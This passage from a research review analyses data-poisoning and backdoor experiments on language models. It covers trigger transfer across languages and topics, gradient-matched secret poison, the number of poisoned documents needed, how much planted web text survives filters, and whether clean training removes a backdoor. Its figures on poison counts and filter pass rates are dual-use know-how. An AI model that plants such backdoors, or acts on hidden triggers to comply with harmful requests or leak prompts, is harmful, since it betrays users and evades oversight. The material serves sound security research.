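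In tests by He and colleagues, backdoors transferred across languages more readily in proprietary models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on instructions in one language, a fifth of them poisoned to make the model refuse reasonable requests, and then tested it with translated triggers in 12 languages. The average ASR was 99.5% when the poisoned data was in French and 99.7% when it was in Chinese. The paper's headline figure of 99% across 26 languages comes from a different test, in which the request and trigger stayed in French or Chinese and the model had to answer in another language. That test measured whether the refusal transferred across languages.

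He and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. They tested BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the largest had almost twice the average ASR of the smallest on refusals in the user's language. Llama 3 is a partial exception, with an average ASR below 12% for the hostile sentence and for English refusals, compared with about 95% for Gemma. Some of that difference arises because Llama 3 tended to give its hostile replies and refusals in the language of the prompt, and only English ones counted as successes.

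A later replication, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), reports no transfer between languages in 24 comparisons with three models of one to four billion parameters, but I would not read this as evidence that current models resist cross-language triggers. Poisoning the English data produced the target phrase in only about 1% of English replies from the 3B Llama model, so there was almost no effect to transfer. The description of the set-up also mentions no trigger. Poisoning the Chinese data worked better in Chinese and still did not transfer, which is slightly stronger evidence of resistance.

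### Topics and people

He and colleagues also used a topic as the trigger, which has no fixed wording in any language. They poisoned instructions based on sports news, again in Spanish and Indonesian, and tested BLOOM on other sports stories. The hostile sentence appeared on 94.5% of Chinese prompts and 98.5% of Japanese ones. The Japanese figure is surprising next to the 8.0% for the translated sentence. Perhaps a whole sports story contains many clues, such as names, scores and terms borrowed from English, while the short comment contained only one. The backdoor may instead have spread to news-based instructions in general, but testing this would require prompts about other news. Transfer was also far from complete, with a Japanese rate of 2.5% when the target was a refusal in the user's own language.

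For GPT-4o, they also used mentions of Barack Obama as the trigger. When only the French data was poisoned, the backdoor still worked almost every time in languages with different scripts. His name in Chinese characters shares no letters with its French spelling, so the model must have connected the two through what it already knew about him. However, the test covers only one person, whose name appears constantly in pretraining data in every major language. The backdoor might not transfer for an obscure name.

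*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* replicated an earlier attack that used a topic as the trigger. It poisoned 1% of a set of 52,000 instructions so that answers about the Python programming language would include a harmless but recognisable line of code. The line appeared in 64.5–71.5% of those answers, depending on the model, and in at most 1.5% of answers on a contrasting topic. The backdoor was therefore fairly specific to Python, but prompts about Python usually contain the word "Python", so shared tokens may explain much of this specificity.

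The same paper tried to make models write negatively about Joe Biden. The models' answers about him were positive in about 70% of cases and never negative, while at most 0.5% of answers on the contrasting topic were positive. The paper suggests that the generated training texts, or the model that judged the sentiment, may explain this result. The line of code is the better test because an unpoisoned model would be unlikely to produce it, but may well write positively about a politician.

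### Behaviour that was not in the training data

Unlike the experiments described so far, which tested new triggers for a familiar behaviour, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used a familiar trigger and tested for new behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations that contained risky financial advice, with a fixed trigger as the system message, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. They then asked general questions unrelated to finance, so any harmful answer had to be an extension of what the model had learned.

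The model gave misaligned answers to a little over 60% of such questions when the trigger was present. It had extended bad financial advice to bad advice in general, and this behaviour depended only weakly on the trigger. The paper measures the dependence with a score it calls narrowness, which averaged 19.9 over four triggers and was only 8.2 when the trigger was a string of numbers.

Every training conversation contained the trigger, which explains much of this. In the logistic model, z = b + w·t, t was always 1, so b and w received identical updates. A rise of 8.50 in the log-odds splits evenly between them, so without the trigger the log-odds end at −1.75, which gives the target behaviour a probability of 14.8%. Training included no conversations without the trigger, which could have pushed b back down. When the researchers added a penalty for changes to the model's default behaviour,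 narrowness rose to between 56.6 and 65.4 for all four triggers, while misalignment with the trigger present stayed about the same. So this kind of generalisation can make a backdoor less specific to its trigger, unless something in training protects ordinary behaviour.

### Rules that a model would have to infer

None of these tests shows that a model inferred a rule, because every new trigger shared some tokens or some meaning with the old ones. In an inductive backdoor, the model has to infer a rule from the training examples and apply it to a case they don't include.

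A test of whether a model has learned a rule must distinguish this from memorisation and generalisation by similarity. As an invented example, suppose the poisoned examples pair prime-numbered days of the month, such as the 3rd, 5th and 7th, with the target behaviour, while clean examples mention the other days. Both sets omit the 19th and the 20th. A model that memorised the listed days would have learned no response specific to either date. A model that generalises by similarity should treat them much alike, because the dates are adjacent. Only a model that learned the rule would be expected to show the target behaviour on the 19th and behave normally on the 20th.

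A single success on the 19th would be weak evidence that the model learned the prime-number rule, since it might respond to that day by chance. A control model could be trained on the same number of trigger days, chosen at random. If it responds to the 19th just as often, the prime-number rule doesn't explain the first model's response. The experiment would also need several training runs with different seeds, because many rules fit a short list of numbers (odd days other than 1, 9 and 15, for example) and different runs may learn different ones.

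An attacker who wants a model to behave normally until some date has passed could give it a temporal trigger by training it to respond to news of events that happened after its pretraining data ends. Stories about such events need not share any particular words, but they mention people, products and organisations the model has never seen, and it could respond to those unfamiliar names without any notion of when the events took place. To tell whether the trigger is time or unfamiliarity, a tester could add true but obscure stories from long before the cut-off and invented stories about familiar people. The obscure old stories should set off a trigger based on unfamiliarity but not one based on time. The tester would also have to remove explicit dates from all the stories, or the model could rely on the year.

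### A trigger and response that never occur together

Every poisoned dataset above paired at least some triggers with the target behaviour. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) left this pairing out. Its method is a defence in which the owner of a dataset plants a secret in it, then later checks whether someone's model was trained on the data. The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten random tokens. The complete sequence appears nowhere in the training data, and no reader could infer it.

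The method depends on how gradient descent works. Let Lₛ be the model's loss on the secret response after the secret prompt, and Lₚ its loss on some other text. A training step of size η on the other text changes the secret loss by approximately

ΔLₛ ≈ −η ∇Lₛ · ∇Lₚ

where ∇ stands for the list of gradients for all the weights. If the two lists, treated as vectors, point in similar directions, a step that teaches the model the other text also teaches it the secret. In a toy model with two weights, let the secret's gradient be (3, 4). A text with gradient (4, 3) and a step size of 0.01 lowers the secret loss by about 0.01 × (3·4 + 4·3) = 0.24. A text with gradient (4, −3) leaves it unchanged.

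Bouaziz and colleagues therefore used a model they had trained to search for texts whose gradients aligned closely with that of the secret. They scattered these texts through a clean dataset and trained new models on it from a different random starting point. The new models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

A token of the secret response counted as correct if it was among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. The vocabulary had 49,136 entries, so a random token had about a 0.04% chance of being among them. With four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of getting 17 of the 20 tokens right by luck would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's result had a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

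A p-value of that size does not measure how often the attack succeeds, because a token can be among the top 20 and still have a probability of 1% or less, in which case the model would seldom produce it. In the paper's printed examples, the model gave the secret response only to the secret prompt. It sometimes continued random tokens or random characters with readable English, which matches the fallback prediction.

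Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether the poison worked merely by placing tokens from the secret prompt near tokens from the response. They built other poison from random sequences that each contained one token from the prompt and one from the response, in their proper positions. In a 360-million-parameter model, the best p-value from these sequences was about 10⁻⁴, against 10⁻¹⁴ for the gradient-matched texts, so pairs of tokens explain only part of the effect. Longer combinations of shared tokens may still matter, since the one sample of poison in the paper repeats several words from the end of its secret sequence. Putting the complete secret into the data worked better than either method.

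This method has clear limits as an attack. The attacker needs the target model's tokeniser, and a standard quality filter rejected every poisoned text. The study did not include post-training, and the models were trained on only five to ten billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model. However, the poison did work across model sizes, and poison made with the largest model had the strongest effect on the smallest.

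### One mechanism, several kinds of overlap

In one sense, all these results are the same phenomenon, because the formula for ΔLₛ holds for any two texts. A new file path, a Chinese translation and a random secret all respond to training on other texts because their gradients overlap with the gradients of those texts. Predicting which new strings will set off a backdoor also requires knowing where the overlap comes from, and the experimental designs differ in how well they can show this.

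| Design | What the new input shares with the poisoned examples | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| New file paths | Company name, path format, type of request | A category, as opposed to whole memorised strings |
| Unseen words for "slowly" | Meaning, and a stem or an ending | Neither tokens nor meaning |
| Untranslated trigger in another language | The exact string | Shared tokens |
| Chinese translation of a Spanish and Indonesian trigger | Meaning, and position in the request | Shared meaning, if other added sentences fail |
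| A person's name in another script | The person | Shared meaning |
| Prime-numbered days (hypothetical) | The rule | An inferred rule |
| Random secret with gradient-matched texts | Some tokens, and the direction of the gradient | Learning without the trigger–response pair |

The language experiments give the best reason to distinguish a trigger's tokens from its meaning, because preserving either one does not guarantee that the trigger works. In BLOOM, the English sentence still worked in languages where its translation had almost no effect. Aya did not respond to the same string when the surrounding text was in a new language. Testing only translations would have missed BLOOM's backdoor in German, and testing only the original string in English text would have missed Aya's backdoor in Hindi.

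## Experiments that vary the mix of poisoned and clean documents

A backdoor might require a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. If it requires a fixed share, an attacker has to plant more text as datasets grow, but if it requires a fixed number, adding clean data offers no protection. The gradient argument from the theory section supports a fixed number, at least for a trigger that never appears in clean documents. Experiments that vary poisoned and clean documents separately mostly support this too. However, the number they find ranges from about 15 examples to 1,000, and clean data still affects how closely the behaviour depends on its trigger.

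### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million. Souly and colleagues instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how best to use a fixed computing budget. The larger models therefore also saw more clean text, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest.

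The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training set at random positions, giving 12 combinations of model and poison count. To vary the amount of clean text without changing the model, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount, which added another 12. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The target behaviour was producing gibberish, so each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

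Gibberish has no fixed wording to check for, so they measured how improbable the output was. The perplexity of a generated text y with m tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/m) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If that mean is 5%, the perplexity is 20. If the trigger lowers it to 0.24%, the perplexity rises to about 417. Each model continued 300 held-out excerpts with and without the trigger, and Souly and colleagues compared the averages. They treat an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is noticeably degraded by then. An average doesn't give the share of prompts that turn into gibberish. An increase of 250 could mean a rise of 250 on every excerpt, or of 500 on half of them and none on the rest.

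With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13B model

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600M model's data, a share more than 20 times as large, but the backdoor was no stronger in that model. In Anthropic's charts, the 600M model ended with an increase of about 240, while the other three ended above 400. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460.

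The charts also show when each backdoor appeared. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity began to rise after about 45% of training in the 2B model (roughly 110 poisoned documents seen), 55–60% in the 7B and 13B models (140–150), and 75% in the 600M model (190). With 500, it began to rise in all four models after 20–25% of training, or 100–125 poisoned documents. The runs with 100 poisoned documents therefore ended about where the effect begins, so their failure to produce a backdoor does not show that 100 is a safe number in general.

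Larger models had more clean text to dilute the poison, but they may also learn more from each example, and the two effects could cancel. The runs on half and twice the usual data separate these effects over a fourfold range of clean text, and the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in each. The experiments cannot separate the effects over the full range, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, because model size and data grew together.

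Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters, or for harder targets such as insecure code and bypassed safety training. The researchers tested all 72 models straight after pretraining, so the experiments don't show whether a backdoor planted with 250 poisoned documents would survive the post-training that a public chatbot goes through.

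### The same count in different arrangements

For finer comparisons, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B from its halfway checkpoint, using their English-to-German backdoor. In one set of runs over 300 training steps, they varied the poisoned share between runs from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with a lower share took longer to reach a given attack success rate, but needed about the same number of poisoned samples.

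The experiments also varied how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step) and how much of that batch carried the trigger (10%, 25% or 50%). The frequency made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them.

Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses many of the poisoned samples in one update. The optimiser may also contribute, because common optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a batch with five times as many poisoned samples need not produce a step five times as large.

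In a related experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers took three Pythia checkpoints that had seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text and trained each on entirely poisoned batches. All three reached a high ASR after four such batches, so seeing up to four times as much clean text beforehand made no difference, at least at a fixed learning rate. But a Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples, so four batches contain 4,096 samples, many times the 250 documents that sufficed in the main experiment. The two backdoors differ, so the comparison is loose, but it helps to show that the required count is "near-constant" in the sense that it stays about the same when only the amount of clean data changes. It can be very different under another training procedure.

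### Fine-tuning with a hundred times as much clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data more widely in these experiments, with datasets ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The extra clean data consisted only of harmless instructions, because the number of refusals depended on the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that adding a lot of unrelated clean text does little to prevent this backdoor. Clean examples in which the trigger appears and the model still refuses would oppose the backdoor directly, but the datasets contained none.

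The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service and tested both harmful compliance and the switch to German. For the German backdoor, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an ASR of 80% with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, although they ran most settings at the largest size only once. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Raising the service's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% from 90 to 20. A higher learning rate also reduced the number needed for Llama.

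Clean data has more influence when it comes before the poison. Llama learned the backdoor best when the poisoned examples were mixed evenly through the dataset. When Souly and colleagues put the poison at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor but 20 were not, and the model needed fewer after 1,000 examples of harmless fine-tuning than after 10,000. They have no good explanation for this. They are inconsistent about poison placed at the start, reporting in the text that 20 examples were enough but in a figure caption that early poison was mostly ineffective. Poison at the end also failed when the learning rate declined steadily during training, because the last updates were too small.

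### A formula for the Llama results

To summarise these runs, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for a simple equation that fits the data. For a dataset of n examples, of which β are poisoned, it produced

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The exponent is minus 0.86 to the power β. Each extra poisoned example multiplies it by 0.86, so it shrinks towards zero and the size of the dataset matters less and less. With 20 poisoned examples, 0.86²⁰ is about 0.049, and increasing the dataset tenfold gives

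n = 10,000: 0.86 × 10,000^(−0.049) ≈ 0.55

n = 100,000: 0.86 × 100,000^(−0.049) ≈ 0.49

An attacker could restore the original rate with very few extra poisoned examples. The formula gives the same ASR whenever 0.86^β · ln n is the same, so the attacker would need ln(ln 100,000 / ln 10,000) / 0.151, or about 1.5, extra examples. The table gives the formula's values for other counts.

| Poisoned examples (β) | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
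|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Adding clean data noticeably reduces the attack success rate only when the backdoor is weak. With 10 poisoned examples, making the dataset 100 times larger cuts the rate by almost two-thirds, but with 40 it has almost no effect.

Souly and colleagues warn that many equations fit the same range of data, and that adding or removing some runs, or allowing the search different mathematical operations, can produce a different one. The Llama formula cannot exceed 86%, although the model they examined in detail, with 100 poisoned examples, complied with 96% of triggered requests. Their formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β), reaches 80% at 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and at 37 when n is 100,000, but the experiments needed 50–90. Rounding may explain the gap, since replacing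 0.9 with 0.94 gives 54 and 63. An equation this sensitive to rounding can describe a trend, but it is not a reliable way to predict what happens in a dataset of billions of documents.

For Pythia, the search produced ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β), which does not contain n. Here β seems to count fully poisoned batches rather than samples, since the formula gives an ASR of 90% at β = 4.

### Other behaviours, other counts

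Lelle's adapter backdoor, with the RFC citation as its trigger, needed far fewer examples. Ten poisoned examples had no effect. The mean ASR over three adapters at each count was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. Between 18 and 22 examples, the result depended heavily on the random seed, which also determined which prompts Lelle poisoned. With 25 poisoned examples, the standard adapter reached 100%, while one with half as many trainable weights reached 53%.

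This experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data, because the clean set always contained the same 546 prompts. "Number of examples" is also ambiguous, since it can mean distinct examples or exposures. Training ran for up to 200 steps of 16 examples, or 3,200 in all, so the model saw each example between five and six times, and the 25 poisoned examples amounted to about 140 exposures. Souly and colleagues' Llama and GPT-3.5 runs made only one pass over the data.

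Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, used poisoned examples that contained no harmful answers. Each example paired a harmful request, followed by a one-word trigger, with only the word "Sure" as the response. The remaining data contained an equal number of harmful requests paired with refusals, plus ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned.

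With about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly every reply to a triggered request with "Sure", whatever the size of the model or the dataset. They went on to give a harmful answer in 60–80% of cases, although no training response had contained one. Without the trigger, the 1B model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The harmless-looking pairs had taught the models to begin by agreeing, and the harmful content came from what the models already knew. When Tan and colleagues used only harmless requests in the poisoned examples, the models needed about 150 to learn the opening word reliably, and the 1B model answered only about 20% of triggered harmful requests.

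GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" after about 50 examples, but its responses ended after that word. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which keeps agreement separate from the content of an answer. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-3.5-turbo copied the training responses, which also ended after "Sure", more exactly than the Llama models did.

A replication with agents found a much higher threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to add an unwanted tool call (an instruction to run a command) whenever the date in its system message fell in a particular year. Their 161 runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when almost half the data was poisoned,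 and success became common only from about 1,000. Success did not rise or fall steadily with the poisoned share of the data.

This suggests that the count matters, but it is weaker evidence about clean data than the Llama experiment because the clean set varied only fourfold. The result also depended on chance near the threshold. In one setting, four runs finished with almost the same training loss, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run per setting therefore can't locate a threshold well, which is a weakness of Hu and colleagues' tests of their command-line agents at poisoning rates below 0.1%.

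| Experiment | Target behaviour | Poison count at which it became reliable | Clean data tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | Between 100 and 250 | 6–260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Replies in German | 50–90 | About 1,000–100,000 examples |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama | "Sure" as the first word | About 50 | 1,000–10,000 examples in total |
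| Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | One wrong label | 23–25 | 546 examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | An added tool call | 750–1,000 | 795–3,181 examples |

Several features of the agent experiment could explain its high count. The added tool call contributed only a small part of the training loss, because each poisoned conversation also contained many normal tool calls and replies, whereas in the "Sure" experiment the whole response was the behaviour to learn. Each poisoned conversation also had a clean twin that differed only in the year and the added call, so the model could not rely on any other feature to tell them apart. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test these explanations, and the experiments in the table also differ in learning rate, number of passes over the data and definition of success.

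### The effect of clean data on precision

In the agent experiment, clean examples had little effect on whether the model learned the behaviour, but they helped confine it to requests containing the trigger. Of the 36 installed backdoors with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 produced the unwanted call on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The simple logistic model predicts this, since only clean examples lower the general tendency b.

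The clean conversations also contained a date, but from an earlier year, so they paired a near-trigger with normal behaviour, unlike the experiments with altered triggers. Models trained on enough of these examples usually learned to respond to the year rather than to the presence of a date. A comparison with the same number of undated clean conversations would be needed to show that the contrast between years mattered, and not just the amount of clean data.

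Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-3.5. With the same number of poisoned examples, the rate of harmful answers without the trigger was about 15% when the dataset had 1,000 examples and close to zero when it had 2,500. Extra clean data may therefore make a backdoor harder to notice, because the trigger still works but the model misbehaves less often without it.

### Model size and the amount of poison

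Bowen and colleagues concluded in their 2024 paper *Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues consider their results compatible with this. If extra clean data weakens a backdoor even slightly, something else must compensate in the larger models, and faster learning is the obvious candidate. Lelle's results also suggest that larger models are more susceptible. With five poisoned examples, the trigger worked 58% of the time in a 7B model and never in the 1.5B model. Tan and colleagues, however, found about the same threshold in their 1B and 8B models.

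Larger models can appear more vulnerable to poisoning partly because the poison is measured as a share of the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, then measured how often each model assigned a statement a higher probability when it favoured that company. This bias was general and did not depend on a trigger. A planted share of 0.001% raised the preference by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

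But the larger models also trained on more text, about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share contained 20 times as many planted tokens. The next table sorts the results by the approximate number of planted tokens.

| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of training data | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150M | 0.001% | 4.7 |
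| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 1,040,000 | 260M | 0.01% | 15.1 |
| 2,840,000 | 709M | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5,200,000 | 1.3B | 0.01% | 18.7 |

The rise closely follows the number of planted tokens, regardless of model size. The 65M model at 0.01% and the 709M model at 0.001% were trained on nearly the same amount of planted text, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on 11 times as much other text. The effect levels off above a few million planted tokens, and at a share of 0.1% all five models gained between 18.6 and 20.7 points.

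This independently supports the importance of the absolute amount and extends the finding from triggers to a general preference. The agreement is imperfect and doesn't rule out an effect of size. Every model was trained on the same 40 texts for each pair of companies, repeated as often as needed to reach the required share, so the table measures the effect of repetition rather than of the number of different documents. The figures come from the models before instruction tuning, which removed most of the shift in the larger models.

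### How much planted text reaches a training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An attacker on the open web has to get it past the programs that collect and filter pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in public comment sections would get through, by multiplying the probabilities of three stages:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(the page passes the filters)

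For the first stage, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved copies with planted ones, without posting anything online, and ran the text extractor used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. It kept 71.9% of the comments. Dolma 3's filters then removed most of the pages: 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the rest passed the quality check, or about 5.5% altogether. The result is

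0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of the pages that an attacker might try. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, the attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The estimate could be too high, because some sites block automated posts in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. It also covers only one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the planted text made little difference to whether a page passed. Comparing poisoned pages with ordinary ones is necessary because a filter that removes 95% of the poisoned pages may remove nearly as many of the others. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, with raw web pages and real technical documentation as baselines, to test filters on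 the output of tools that feed useless text to AI companies' crawlers.

The 0.13% and the 250 documents cannot be combined to show that 190,000 comments could plant the gibberish backdoor, because the poisoned text was different. The planted comments were readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long runs of random tokens. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web text before training on it. About two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived, but the rewriting removed the signal from the gibberish attack. Rewriting would therefore probably remove the kind of poison used to obtain the count of 250, and nobody has measured the corresponding count for a backdoor built from text as ordinary as the comments.

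## Experiments on whether later clean training removes the response

Developers train a pretrained model further before they release it, so a backdoor from poisoned web text matters to users only if it survives that training. Experimental results are mixed. After three stages of clean training, one backdoor still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts, while a single clean stage reduced another's success rate to near zero. Much of the difference comes from what the clean data contained. Clean examples that discourage the target behaviour can weaken a backdoor quickly, even if they never include the trigger. Unrelated clean text usually weakens it slowly and sometimes has no measurable effect.

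### Early evidence of persistence

Later papers regularly cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that backdoors persist. The researchers fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to put security flaws into code, or to give a hostile reply, when a trigger such as a particular year appeared in the prompt. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. According to Souly and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning was the most effective defence in *Sleeper Agents*, especially for smaller models.

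Those backdoors came from fine-tuning on a large amount of poisoned data, and someone who can only publish web pages cannot tamper with that stage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained five models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on helpful conversations and safe replies, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

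The result depended on the target behaviour. When the target was gibberish, Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model was above 100. After both clean stages, the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models were as fluent as unpoisoned ones. A poisoning rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The backdoor was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens.

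A second trigger made the model repeat its own prompt, which could expose private instructions. The score was the length of the longest sequence of prompt tokens that reappeared in order, divided by the length of the prompt, so a reply that reproduced 60 tokens of an 80-token prompt scored 75%. The researchers compared the best of ten replies with the best of ten from an unpoisoned model that received a handwritten request for its prompt. The trigger exposed less of the prompt than the handwritten request in the 604M model and more in the larger models.

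The third trigger was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but it did not increase the share of unsafe replies. Souly and colleagues describe this as a backdoor that mostly failed to persist. Zhang and colleagues say instead that the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, so the clean stages had little to remove. The trigger did often make the models produce incoherent text, which a test that counted only harmful answers would have missed.

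The fourth behaviour had no trigger. The poisoned data favoured one product over another, or a false fact over a true one, in 100 fixed comparisons. The preference remained after both stages of clean training when the researchers asked new questions about the same pairs. However, instruction tuning removed most of a similar bias in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

### Slow decline under unrelated clean data

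Souly and colleagues measured how an English-to-German backdoor fades when pretraining continues on ordinary text. They planted it in Pythia-6.9B using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, waited until the attack success rate was close to 100%, and then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly in all three cases, though at different speeds. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement soon after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

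In a related run, the researchers trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five entirely poisoned batches, then completed the remaining 1,000 or so steps of its normal training schedule. The attack success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps. For example, a rate that fell 10 percentage points between steps 1 and 10 would fall another 10 by step 100 and another 10 by step 1,000. The learning rate was at its lowest during these steps, which probably slowed the decline.

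Souly and colleagues, by contrast, took Llama models with the backdoor for harmful requests and fine-tuned them further on harmless instructions only. After 100,000 examples the attack success rate was near zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean data contained neither the trigger nor any harmful request, so unrelated data can eventually remove the response. But few developers would fine-tune on 100,000 examples just in case a backdoor is present, and this backdoor had itself been planted by fine-tuning, with a modest number of examples.

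### Clean data that oppose the target behaviour

A much smaller dataset was enough when it trained the model directly against the behaviour. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues simulate safety training for the German backdoor, with German answers standing in for harmful ones. The clean examples are therefore German questions with English answers, and they don't have to contain the trigger.

The researchers further trained two GPT-3.5-turbo models on clean examples. They had previously fine-tuned one model on 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other on 180 among 10,000. Between 50 and 100 clean examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 lowered the attack success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. Pythia had learned the backdoor in pretraining, and the researchers trained it on 2,000 clean examples, with and without earlier fine-tuning on 52,000 ordinary instructions. Its attack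 success rate fell almost to 0% either way.

The appendix reports that the pretraining backdoor did not survive, which contradicts a common reading of the paper. Hu and colleagues, for example, cite the paper as evidence that pretraining poison survives supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

A small extension of the logistic model shows how examples without the trigger could have such a large effect. Let z be the log-odds of a German answer:

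z = b + w·t + g·q

Here q is 1 if the question is in German, and the rest is as in the earlier example, with b at −6 and w at 8.50. The trigger therefore produces a German answer to an English question 92.4% of the time. If g is 10, the log-odds of a German answer to a German question without the trigger are 4, so the model answers in German 98% of the time.

Training on an English answer to a German question produces a large update, because the model confidently predicts a German answer. The update lowers b and g equally and leaves w unchanged, because t is 0. If training continues until the log-odds for German questions have fallen from 4 to −4, b drops by 4, to −10. The log-odds for an English question with the trigger are then −10 + 8.50 = −1.50, and the ASR is 18%. Training on ordinary English questions with English answers would have had almost no effect, because the model already answers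 them in German only 0.25% of the time. The first update from such an example is about 400 times smaller than the first from a German question with an English answer.

In this model, training has not changed w, so the trigger is still associated with German. The attack success rate has fallen because German answers have become less likely in general. Anything that made them more likely again would also restore much of the response to the trigger.

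### Preference training against a fine-tuned backdoor

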